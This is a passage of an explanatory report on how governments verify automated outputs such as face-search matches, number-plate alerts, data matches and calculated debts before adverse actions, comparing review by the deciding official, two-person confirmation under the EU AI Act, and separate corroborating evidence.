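# Independent verification of automated outputs in high-stakes government decisions

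## Automated outputs in government decisions and what verifying them means

Police forces, benefit agencies and border authorities use computer systems to pick out people, such as someone whose face resembles a suspect's, a claimant whose records conflict, or a household that seems to owe money. An automated output is anything such a system gives an official, such as a match, a score, a flag or a calculated amount. Some outputs are wrong, and an official who acts on one may arrest someone who had no part in the crime, stop a benefit a family depends on, demand a debt nobody owes, or remove an eligible voter from the roll. Decisions like these, which harm a particular person, are called adverse actions. Many laws and agency policies require somebody to verify an output before the agency takes an adverse action based on it, but they differ a good deal on what verifying involves.

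The outputs differ too. In a face search, for example, a detective submits a still of an unknown person from a shop's security camera, and the system returns photographs of people who look similar, usually with names attached.

Data matching means comparing two sets of records by computer to find people whose entries agree or conflict. Britain's National Fraud Initiative does this with public bodies' payroll, benefit and other records, so a council might learn that a man who claims an out-of-work benefit also appears on a hospital's payroll. He may be cheating, but he may also share a name and birth date with a hospital porter, or have left the job last month. Under the Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice*, updated in May 2026, a match indicates an inconsistency, and nobody may assume fraud or error until someone has investigated.

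To calculate a debt, a program takes the wages that employers reported for a claimant, works out the benefit that the rules allowed, subtracts this from what the agency paid, and reports the difference as money owed. A fraud flag comes from a similar process that produces a warning or a risk score instead.

When a data match or a calculated debt is wrong, the cause is usually an error in a record, such as an outdated entry or a misfiled wage, or in the rule the program applies to it. A face search can produce a wrong name even when every record is correct and the software is working as designed, because of how the search works.

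### How a face search works

The probe image is the picture that the investigator submits. Investigators can often choose from many frames of a video, and some investigators alter the picture before submitting it. Clare Garvie, writing in 2023 for the NACDL, the US association of criminal defense lawyers, lists edits from real investigations, including pasting another person's open eyes over the subject's closed ones. The software cannot distinguish the added eyes from the original face.

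The software then finds the face, crops it and shrinks it, often to a square 112 pixels wide. A neural network turns that image into a list of numbers, called a template. According to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, developers train these networks on many photographs of many people until pictures of the same person yield similar templates and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones.

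The system then searches the gallery, a collection of known faces that might come from booking photographs or driver's licenses. It usually compares the probe's template with every template in the gallery and computes a similarity score for each pair. A higher score means a closer resemblance. The score is not the probability that the two photographs show the same person, although people often read it that way, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a match. Developers choose their own scales, and the National Academies mention one that runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 19,000.

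Finally, the system sorts the gallery by score and returns the highest-scoring faces as a candidate list. The system's owner can set a threshold, the minimum score a face needs to make the list. An example in Grother's *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. A threshold of 3.0 leaves one of them, while a threshold of zero sends all eight to a human reviewer, who has to decide which, if any, is the person in the probe image.

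Police investigators normally run face searches with no similarity threshold. The system ranks faces by how closely they resemble the probe image, so it can return a candidate even when the right person is not in the gallery. If a thief has never had a booking photograph taken, every name on the list is wrong, and the first belongs to whoever in the gallery looks most like the thief. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that the investigator has no way to know in advance whether the right person is in the gallery.

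The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) measures the effect in a laboratory test. Testers at the British measurement institute ran 3,914 searches of a gallery of about 180,000 images for people they had deliberately left out of it, and examined the results at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Searches for absent people that returned a false candidate | Searches for people in the gallery that found them |
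|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,010 | 5% | 100% |
| 3,500 | 0% | 100% |
| 8,640 | 0% | 90% |

These figures strongly favor searching with a threshold, but they come from a test in which every photograph was in focus and showed the whole face, and the scores of right and wrong matches did not overlap. Blur or low resolution can lower a true match's score to the level of the lookalikes' scores. Pangelinan and colleagues tuned a threshold on good photographs and then degraded the probe images. Of the people who were in the gallery, the system still recognized fewer than 2% as being there. The National Academies describe a heavily blurred portrait that NIST searched against 12 million other faces. Only two algorithms found the right man, one ranking him 16th and the other 42nd. Any threshold that removed the strangers ranked above him would have removed him too. Police accept lists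 full of wrong faces to avoid losing the occasional right one. A reviewer must then reject the wrong ones, and according to the National Academies that reviewer may have no training and little time.

One-to-one comparison checks whether a person is who she claims to be. At a passport gate, the system compares a traveler's face with the photograph in her passport and opens the gate if the score clears the threshold. A one-to-many search has more chances to produce a false match because it compares the unknown face with everyone in the gallery. Grother cites Apple's figure of roughly one false match per million for unlocking a phone by face. At that rate, a search that compared a face with 12 million unrelated people, one at a time, would produce about twelve false matches on average. Border agencies use both techniques. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026)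 describes US officers checking departing travelers against their own documents, and also searching a small gallery of the passengers expected at the airport that day.

Engineers call one-to-one comparison "verification". In this sense, verification is done by the machine and is unrelated to an official's duty to check the machine's output.

### Verification, validation, appeal and oversight

Verification in that official sense means checking, before acting on an output, whether it is true of the particular person it concerns, for example whether this is the man in the video or whether this claimant earned this money.

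Validation means testing how often a system is right in general. The National Physical Laboratory's evaluation shows why it cannot replace verification. The same algorithm, searching the same gallery, was perfect at one setting and at another returned a false candidate every time the person was absent. Someone checking a candidate list needs to know how good the picture was in that particular search, what the threshold was, and whether the person was in the gallery. Nobody can learn the last of these from a test report. Agencies still need validation, because without it they cannot know how much checking each output needs. Garvie objects that no study has measured the accuracy of the complete process, algorithm and officer together, as police actually use it.

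An appeal may correct a mistaken decision, but only after the person has spent the night in a cell or missed the rent, and she usually has to notice the error, find the right office and produce the proof herself. Verification makes the agency responsible for checking for errors before it decides.

General human oversight is broader and vaguer than verification. An agency may train its operators, monitor error rates and appoint an official who can switch the system off, and still let a false match through because none of those people looked at that match. Putting a person "in the loop" does not guarantee verification either, since a clerk may approve each flag as it arrives without checking it.

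In criminal cases, a lead is information that justifies further investigation. US law requires probable cause for an arrest or an arrest warrant, which means reasonable grounds, based on known facts, to believe that the person committed the crime. This is far less than the proof needed for a conviction. Most US police agencies treat a face match as a lead, according to Garvie, and the Michigan State Police print a warning to that effect, in capitals, at the top of the report sent to the investigator. To get from a lead to probable cause, an officer needs corroboration, meaning further evidence that makes the output more likely to be true. Garvie argues that this rule often isn't followed in practice, because in many cases the face match has been the main or only evidence of identity. The Cabinet Office has a similar rule for data matches, which treats a match as a reason to look into someone's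 case and requires that this be done.

### What makes a check independent

Rules often call for an "independent" check. A check is independent when its errors do not share a cause with the errors in the output. A check can be more independent if it uses a different source of information, a different method, or a different person who has not seen the output.

Suppose a benefit agency's file on a claimant includes wages that someone else earned. A clerk enters the wages into the agency's calculator and gets a debt of $3,000. A second clerk, who has not seen that figure, enters the same wages into the same calculator and also gets $3,000. Her check would have caught a typing error by the first clerk, but it could not catch the misfiled wages or a mistake in the formula, because she used the same file and the same calculator. Working out the debt by hand from the benefit rules might reveal a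 mistake in the formula. Somebody would have to ask the employer or the claimant to discover that the wages were not his.

Checking an output with a different method can provide a less independent check than it appears to. Pangelinan and colleagues ran searches through ten face-matching programs to test whether agreement among them could show that a person was in the gallery, on the reasoning that different programs should return different lookalikes. Yet when the person was absent and the photographs were good, two programs still returned the same wrong person in about 35% of searches of a gallery of nearly 13,000 people. All ten agreed on the same wrong person in about 6%. The programs shared a design and a set of training photographs and differed only in the random numbers from which their training began, so rival companies' products might agree on a wrong face less often. Some overlap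 would probably remain, because some people really do look alike, and most programs and most people will find them similar. How much an officer adds by comparing the two photographs therefore depends on how likely such a lookalike is, as well as on the officer's eyesight.

Official definitions of verification by a second person are looser than a layman would expect. NIST's *verification (phase of examination method)*, an entry in a lexicon for forensic examiners, defines verification as an independent examination by one or more examiners, but notes that "independent" does not necessarily mean unaware of the earlier conclusion. A colleague who knows that conclusion and agrees with it can satisfy the definition. NIST's *blind verification* covers the stricter practice, in which the later examiner knows neither the first examiner's conclusions nor the observations behind them. A more general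 entry, NIST's *Verification*, rates blind checks as more robust than open ones. A policy that calls only for "independent verification" therefore leaves open whether the second reviewer may see the first one's decision.

Sources can also be less independent than they seem. An eyewitness's memory of the crime doesn't depend on the camera or the software. But if police put the top result of a face search into a photo lineup, they are showing her someone the software chose for his resemblance to the culprit. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and Dhar, 2026) tested this with lookalikes from galleries of different sizes. The larger the gallery, the more likely witnesses were to identify the wrong person, and the more confident they were in doing so. A larger gallery contains closer lookalikes, and a face similar enough to rank first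 is apt to mislead the witness too. Records that put the suspect in another city on the day of the crime avoid this problem because their accuracy doesn't depend on what he looks like.

### Who should check, and with what

One view is that the official making the decision should verify the output, because the person who answers for an arrest or a benefit cut should examine it and be free to reject it. Others want a second trained person to reach the same conclusion before the output goes any further. A third group would require evidence from a separate source, however many people have reviewed the output. Others see no need for a further check, at least where the system is accurate enough, or the consequence mild enough, that the burden of checking would outweigh the benefit. Some would ban the use outright, as Oregon and New Hampshire have done for face recognition combined with police body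 cameras.

People combine these positions. In *Facial recognition is solving crimes*, Erickson and Merkle ask for a trained second reviewer with no connection to the case, and then for evidence that investigators have gathered independently. They ask for these checks even though they work in the security industry, whose trade association Erickson runs, and have a commercial interest in police use of the technology. The two requirements catch different mistakes. A careful reviewer can reject a poor resemblance, but if an innocent man in the gallery photograph looks very much like the thief, clearing him will take evidence other than his face.

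## The case for review by the deciding official

Many rules make the official who will act on an output responsible for checking it. That official often knows things that a specialist in another office does not. If a man claiming an out-of-work benefit also appears on a hospital's payroll, the officer handling his claim may already have a letter on file saying that he left the hospital last month, and she can phone the hospital that morning if she has doubts. Sometimes nobody else could do the check in time. A patrol officer driving behind a car that a camera has flagged as stolen cannot send the alert to headquarters and wait for an opinion.

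When one identifiable person decides, a court or a manager can later ask her what she looked at and why she believed it, which they can't ask a program. In its *Resolution Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (2025), the Global Privacy Assembly, an international group of privacy regulators, lists greater institutional accountability among the benefits of genuine human oversight. Dividing the check among several people can weaken it, because each may assume that someone else has done it. Something like this happened in San Francisco in 2009.

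### Number-plate readers

A police number-plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate to text and looks for that text on a list of wanted plates. San Francisco's police knew that their readers sometimes misread plates, and trained officers not to stop a car until they had read the plate themselves and then confirmed with the database that it was wanted.

In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described a case in which both steps were possible but only one was taken. Late one night, a license plate reader on a patrol car misread Denise Green's plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. The officers in that car could not read the blurry photograph and already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the alert for someone else to act on. The dispatcher confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted and said it belonged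 to a gray GMC truck.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim, patrolling nearby, saw Green's dark Lexus and noticed that the first three characters of its plate matched. He called for backup and followed her, and although he had a clear view of the plate while stopped behind her at a red light, he never read all of it. At least four officers then pointed guns at Green while Kim handcuffed her on her knees. Kim ran her full plate only after officers had searched her and the car. By her account, the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes. The ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error* cites her lawyer as saying that Green, a driver for the city's transit system, needed counseling and missed several weeks of work.

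Kim admitted that he would have had no grounds for the stop if he had read the whole plate. His case strongly supports review by the deciding official. The misreading came from a bad photograph, but Kim had the plate itself in front of him. He needed no special training to compare its seven characters with the seven he had heard on the radio.

Looking at the plate tells the officer only which characters are on it. Suppose the plate reader gets every character right, but the police recovered the car last week and nobody canceled the theft report. Looking at the plate won't tell the officer that the driver owns the car. Calling the dispatcher will help if the list in the patrol car is out of date but the central record is current. If the central record is wrong, the dispatcher will repeat the error, and somebody would have to ask the owner or the officer who recovered the car. In Green's case,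 the dispatcher gave an accurate answer about someone else's truck.

Knowing the context did not help Kim much either. He knew that the wanted plate belonged to a gray truck and that he was following a burgundy Lexus. The court thought this mismatch arguably called for more checking. The defendants instead inferred that the driver had put stolen plates on the Lexus to avoid detection. Thieves do this, so the inference wasn't absurd, but an official who already believes an alert can interpret a good deal of contrary evidence as consistent with it.

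The trial judge had ruled for the city without a trial, reasoning that Kim could assume the officers in the first car had read the plate. The department had no policy on who should read it. The appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the case back because a jury could find that Kim should have checked for himself. The court noted, and the city did not dispute, that an unconfirmed alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion, the level of justification for a brief investigative stop. If a colleague had told Kim that he had read the plate, Kim could have relied on that, even if the colleague was mistaken.

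Even a properly checked alert may not justify drawn guns. In *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), the Ninth Circuit cited Green's case as clearly established law that officers can be liable for a "high-risk" stop, which typically involves handcuffing a driver at gunpoint, when they have only reasonable suspicion.

### When the law requires a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when another law authorizes the decision. According to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from a London local-government technology office, people subject to such decisions have the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome.

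Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch data protection authority, treats a decision as solely automated when no human has intervened meaningfully. Otherwise, an agency could avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve". Regulators have enforced this reading, at least against companies. Dastra, a privacy-software firm, reports that Uber was fined about €825 million for closing drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings without real human intervention.

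But if an official takes a meaningful part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. LOTI notes that other laws may still require human review and openness in such cases. Article 22 does not specify what the official must check.

Britain inherited Article 22 but has since replaced it with provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new provisions took effect on February 5, 2026, according to the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They turn a general ban with exceptions into general permission with safeguards. An agency may now let a computer make most significant decisions alone, provided the agency informs the person affected and lets her respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The Public Law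 Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that this removes an existing right to meaningful human involvement for all decisions except those that use specially protected data.

That exception covers health data and biometric data used to identify someone. A decision based on a face match therefore still needs a human, unless the person has consented or certain legal conditions apply, while a decision based on ordinary wage records may not need one. The Act also gives little guidance on what "meaningful" means. The amended UK version of the GDPR, or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), names one factor to consider, which is how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. It lets ministers decide by regulation which cases count.

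Parallel rules for the police in the *Data Protection Act 2018* let a force skip the usual safeguards for a solely automated decision if, for instance, informing the suspect would prejudice an investigation. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The human check therefore comes after the adverse action, which makes it closer to an internal appeal than to verification.

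US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud. For high-impact uses, agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", train operators and, when appropriate, provide timely human review for people who want to challenge a result. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot avoid these requirements by adding a reviewer.

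The memorandum does not define "suitable" oversight, and it does not expressly require anyone to check each output before acting on it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after a written risk assessment. The memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, which would leave out simple data matches and debt calculations, even though these can harm people just as badly. The memorandum also does not cover city police departments, like the one that stopped Green, because they aren't federal.

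Canada requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four impact levels, from Level I, where effects are slight and brief, to Level IV, where they are severe and irreversible. The 2023 version allowed systems at Levels I and II to decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV "the final decision must be made by a human". The government amended the directive in June 2025. A draft of the changes, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept that division and proposed that humans at the upper two levels review outputs "for accuracy and appropriateness", with the power to override them. Such a review is much closer to verification than merely having a human sign the decision.

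The directive also avoids the difficulty with "solely". According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even to systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision.

A questionnaire sets the level, and the scoring can have strange results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, gives a system up to 169 points for risk. A system with 90 points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. If the department gets at least 80% of the points available for mitigation, such as consulting experts, protecting privacy and keeping audit trails, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. This lowers the score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II. Under both the 2023 wording and the draft, a human would then no longer have to make the final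 decision. These mitigation measures may all be worthwhile, but few of them would reveal an error in a particular applicant's record.

### Passenger data and objective criteria

EU law is more specific about air travelers. Airlines send booking data to a passenger information unit in each country, which uses computers to compare the data with police databases and with patterns thought to indicate terrorism or serious crime. *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires every positive match to be "individually reviewed by non-automated means" to establish whether the police or another authority needs to act. The unit may pass on a traveler's data only case by case, after that review. So the reviewer is an analyst who decides whether to pass the match on, before it reaches any officer who might detain the traveler.

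The analyst has many false matches to reject. EDRi, a digital-rights group that opposes the scheme, reports in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that the Court of Justice acknowledged that five out of six people flagged by the automated processing are flagged wrongly. At that rate, an analyst who passed on 600 matches without checking them would refer about 500 wrongly flagged people to the authorities.

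In *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that governments must limit their powers under the directive to what is strictly necessary, according to its press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The legal commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* says the judgment also requires each state to lay down clear and precise "objective review criteria enabling its agents to verify" a match during human review. The directive itself had required only that a person review the match. With criteria, the analyst has questions to answer, perhaps whether the passport number matches as well as the name, and her supervisor can check whether she answered them.

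The court also objected to systems whose workings nobody can explain. If the analyst cannot find out why a program flagged a traveler, she cannot judge whether the reason was good, and the traveler cannot effectively challenge it in court.

### A reviewer who sees only the output

A clerk who receives only a name and a risk score cannot tell a correct flag from a mistaken one, so she can only approve the flag or reject it at random. Critics of human review often start from this case, and it is hard to dispute. The EDPS, which supervises privacy in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and should not become a way to deflect responsibility for what the system does. Its list of mistaken assumptions includes that operators have the authority to decide and that they have a workable way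 to override the system. Even a reviewer who has both can miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it.

Defenders reply that the law can require agencies to give the official time, training, the full file and authority to disagree. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that policymakers should regulate the whole system of human and machine together instead of carelessly adding a person to it. Dutch guidance from July 2025, which Digital Policy Alert summarizes in *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, requires assessors to consider relevant factors beyond those the algorithm used. This answers the objection, since the clerk must then have something besides the output to look at. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) asks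 for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter methods elsewhere.

Agencies can also find out whether their reviewers ever disagree with the system. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, calls for organizations to log each decision in which a reviewer challenges or overrides the system, with the reasons. If five in six passenger matches are wrong and an analyst has rejected one in fifty, her supervisor has good reason to suspect that she isn't checking them. A low rejection rate is much weaker evidence of careless review where nobody knows how many outputs are wrong.

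The reply answers the objection about rubber-stamping, provided that agencies meet these conditions. Most of the conditions appear in guidance and not in the statutes, and meeting them slows a review whose speed was part of its appeal. An officer who must clear 200 flags in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, barely enough time to open the file.

More time would not help her if the file itself is wrong, as when it lists someone else's wages under the claimant's name.

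## The case for confirmation by a second trained reviewer

An officer who reviews matches alone may be tired, rushed or already convinced that a match is correct before she looks. If she approves it after a glance, probably nobody will notice until the person it names complains. Supporters of a two-person rule want a second trained reviewer to examine the match and agree before the agency acts. Many mistakes are accidents that a second person is unlikely to repeat, such as overlooking a scar or opening the wrong record.

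The second reviewer may also be a better judge of the match. A detective who has spent weeks on a burglary wants the match to be right, while an examiner in another office has no stake in the case and may compare faces every day.

A two-person rule is also easy to audit. An inspector can check the form for two names, which is simpler than working out what a reviewer looked at and why she agreed in order to judge whether her review was "meaningful". Auditors have checked compliance with the peer-review rule of New York's police. Two names don't prove that both people looked at the match, but an inspector can question a second approval that came eight seconds after the first.

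Each reviewer may rely on the other, as the San Francisco officers did when they stopped Denise Green. A rule can reduce this risk by requiring each reviewer to examine the match and take responsibility for their own conclusion.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes special duties for "high-risk" systems, some on the provider (usually the company that developed the system) and others on the deployer (the organization that uses it). Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system, and its fifth paragraph adds a two-person rule for one kind of system. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives that paragraph as amended to July 2026.

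That kind is remote biometric identification. The Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17*, describes it as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission's page of examples, *Biometrics*, includes a search for a suspected burglar's face taken from a security camera, but excludes a roadside check in which an officer compares a driver's fingerprint with the one stored on his identity card. Benefit-fraud flags, calculated debts and data matches between payrolls don't identify anyone biometrically, so the two-person rule doesn't cover them, however much money is at stake.

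When the rule applies, the deployer may take "no action or decision" based on the identification until two people have confirmed it. This wording covers more than adverse actions. Read literally, it would stop a detective from visiting the man whose name the search returned, so an unconfirmed match could not be used even as a lead.

The identification must be "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Natural persons are humans, so a second algorithm's agreement does not count. The person who ran the search can apparently be one of the two if she is qualified, leaving the agency to find only one more reviewer. If that reviewer refuses to confirm the match, nothing in the paragraph stops the agency from asking more people until two have agreed, though an agency that took the rule seriously would at least record the refusals.

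Both people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". The European Commission's *Article 26* repeats this requirement for everyone a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system, and adds "the necessary support". Neither article sets a number of training hours or a passing score on a face-comparison test. Authority presumably includes the power to reject a match, since under Article 14 overseers should also be able to disregard or reverse an output. A junior clerk who is good at comparing faces but lacks that power would not qualify.

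The software's provider shares this duty and must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For instance, it could hide the candidate's name until two users with different logins had approved the match, which would be harder to skip than a paper form.

The paragraph exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person rule where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". Only a law can grant the exemption, so a police chief who is short of examiners cannot exempt his own force. But the exemption covers the police forces and border authorities that the rule would otherwise affect most, and it gives no test for what is disproportionate. Negotiators were already widening it in October 2022, according to Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI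 Act redefines biometric recognition conditions*.

Strangely, the exception could mean that a police force planning an arrest needs only one trained person to confirm a match before acting on it, while a public broadcaster searching its archive for a public figure's face needs two. The Commission includes such archive searches in its examples of remote identification, and the broadcaster could not use the exception.

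### Decisions based solely on a match

Article 26(10) of the Act has a separate safeguard for people whom the police identify this way. It covers "post-remote" identification, which means searching recorded images instead of live video. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of such a system. They must also document each use in the police file and report annually to regulators.

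Article 5(3) sets the same bar for live identification in public places, which the Act allows police to use only for a few purposes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* lists them, including searching for missing people, preventing terrorist attacks, and finding suspects in certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Neither bar has an exception for disproportionate burdens, so both protect people even in a country that has exempted its police from the two-person rule.

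The protection in Article 26(10) of the AI Act depends on the word "solely", which also caused trouble in Article 22 of the GDPR. But the GDPR refers to automated *processing*, while the AI Act refers to the system's *output*, which sounds more like a rule about evidence than about who took part in the decision. Suppose a detective studies a face match carefully, gets a colleague to confirm it, and arrests the man with no other evidence against him. If Article 26(10) is a rule about evidence, the arrest breaks it, no matter how many people confirmed the match.

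A government lawyer could argue that the officers' own judgment of the photographs is a second basis for the arrest. The argument is weak because the officers were judging only the output. It may still win, and the courts will have no occasion to apply Article 26(10) for some time.

### When the duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems because, according to its preamble, late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The ban on relying solely on a live identification was already in force, and the amendments did not change its date.

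| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| No adverse decision based solely on a live identification (Article 5(3)) | February 2, 2025 |
| Two-person confirmation (Article 14(5)) and no adverse decision based solely on a search of recorded images (Article 26(10)), for new systems | December 2, 2027 |
| The same two duties, for older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, or sooner after a significant design change |

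A police force that installs a face-search system in November 2027 will therefore have until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the design. AI components of the EU's own large databases have until December 31, 2030, if they are in service before August 2, 2027 (European Commission, 2025).

### Expert checks in Eurodac and Prüm II

Other EU laws already provide for experts to check biometric matches, though with fewer reviewers. Eurodac is a database of fingerprints and facial images that helps governments find out whether an asylum seeker has already applied in another country. A false match could lead officials to believe that an applicant had sought asylum in a country she has never been to.

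Under the 2024 European Union regulation on Eurodac, a trained expert must immediately check and verify the result if only the face matched. If the fingerprints matched as well, the country can choose whether to check the face. A fingerprint expert must check fingerprint results only "where necessary". The 2013 regulation was stricter on this point. Its *Article 25 Carrying out comparisons and transmitting results* (2020), as preserved on Britain's legislation website, required an expert to check the result, without that qualification.

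Matching fingerprints are a good reason to check faces less. A stranger who looks like an asylum seeker won't have her fingerprints, so the fingerprint match is evidence from a largely separate source. But it would not reveal the error if a clerk had stored both her photograph and her fingerprints in someone else's file.

When the final identification shows that a match was wrong, the country must erase the result and notify eu-LISA, the agency that runs the database, within three working days. If countries comply, eu-LISA can count the false matches that reviewers catch, but not the ones they miss.

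The Prüm II regulation lets police in one EU country search police databases in another, including facial images of suspects and convicted people. In the Council of the EU's text, the search returns matching photographs and reference numbers but no names. If the requesting country decides to confirm a match, "at least one qualified member of staff" must review it manually. Once the other country also has a description of the suspected offense, it sends the person's name, date of birth and other details within 48 hours, but a human must first decide to release them.

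At least two people will usually be involved, but only the first has to compare the faces. The second could approve the release without opening either photograph. Holding back the details does help, because the reviewer has to decide before she learns, for example, that the man in the photograph was once arrested for burglary.

### Peer review in Indiana

The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026) comes closer to a two-person rule. The center, part of the state police, runs face searches for other police agencies. A trained analyst searches the gallery and compares the most likely candidates with the probe image by eye. If none seems to match, the analyst tells the requesting agency but does not send the photographs, so the detective never sees a list of lookalikes.

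If the person running the search finds a likely candidate, she "should" send the original probe image and her results to a peer reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, she investigates the candidate's background and compares it with what the police know about the crime, and only then passes on the name. The policy treats the result as a lead that does not establish probable cause.

The policy says analysts "shall" compare images as their training prescribes but only "should" seek peer review, so it is unclear whether an analyst who skips the review has broken a rule. The search procedure allows the next step only if the reviewer agrees, but it doesn't say what happens if she disagrees.

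Sending the reviewer the original image is a sensible precaution because it shows her what the camera recorded, even if the analyst brightened or otherwise edited the picture before searching. But she also receives the analyst's results, so she knows which face she is being asked to approve.

### Whether the second reviewer may know the first answer

Indiana's procedure would meet NIST's definition of verification, which doesn't require blind review. Whether it would satisfy the AI Act depends on what "separately" means.

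Independent confirmation could mean only that each reviewer must do her own check, so that two people cannot sign off after looking together. It could also mean that the second reviewer must not know what the first decided. One argument for the stricter meaning is that a reviewer who starts from a colleague's answer hasn't separated her judgment from his. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, and colleagues who knew the first conclusion confirmed it.

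However, the text gives little support for the stricter meaning. Lawmakers who wanted blind review could have written that the second person must not know the first person's conclusion. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but that concerns deference to the system, not to a colleague. An agency could probably comply by having two people look at the match at different times, even if the second could see the first's signature.

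The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 14, which may settle the matter in practice. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deal with which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements for those systems to later documents. The draft also notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

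An agency can adopt blind review now. It could give the second reviewer the probe image and eight candidates in random order, without scores, and ask her which candidate, if any, is the person in the probe image. If she picks the same face as her colleague, her answer is stronger evidence than a signature approving his choice. She would have to repeat the whole comparison, which could be hard for a small department with only one trained examiner.

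Even Article 14(5) would allow both reviewers to work from the same two photographs. It specifies who must verify an identification, but it doesn't require them to look at anything else.

### Two reviewers and one pair of photographs

Critics object that a second person who studies the same pair of photographs adds no new source of information. If an innocent man looks very much like the thief, he looks like the thief to both reviewers. If the camera was too far away to record the mole on the thief's cheek, neither reviewer can notice that the innocent man lacks it. Well-trained, careful reviewers who don't know each other's answers can still make the same mistake for the same reason, as the ten programs that Pangelinan and colleagues tested sometimes did.

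The objection is correct, but the second reviewer is still useful. Her job is to catch human error, such as a poor resemblance that the first reviewer accepted because the software ranked it first. She needs only the same two photographs to do this.

Catching such errors early also spares innocent people an investigation. Without a second reviewer, a detective might spend a week asking a man's employer and neighbors about him when a colleague could have ruled him out in ten minutes. The detective might also find something that seems to incriminate him, since plenty of innocent people live near the shop or own a dark jacket.

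Supporters can also accept the objection and ask for both safeguards, as Erickson and Merkle do. Indiana's policy partly combines them. The background investigation might show that the candidate was in jail on the day of the crime, which examining his photograph would not reveal. However, the analyst who does this work has already decided that he matches, and she may interpret doubtful details to fit that conclusion, as Sergeant Kim's side did with Green's Lexus. The detective who receives the name must still investigate for herself.

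An investigator who is supposed to look for corroboration of a match may be less inclined to do so after reading that two trained examiners confirmed it. She can easily mistake their agreement for corroboration.

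## The case for evidence from a separate source

Supporters of a third view think that a match alone cannot justify an arrest, however carefully someone reviews it. They would let an agency open an inquiry based on an output, but require it to justify any adverse action with facts from another source. If a face search matches a man to a shop thief, detectives may investigate him and arrest him if they find the stolen watches in his apartment. A judge could test such a case by removing the match from the warrant application and deciding whether the remaining evidence was enough.

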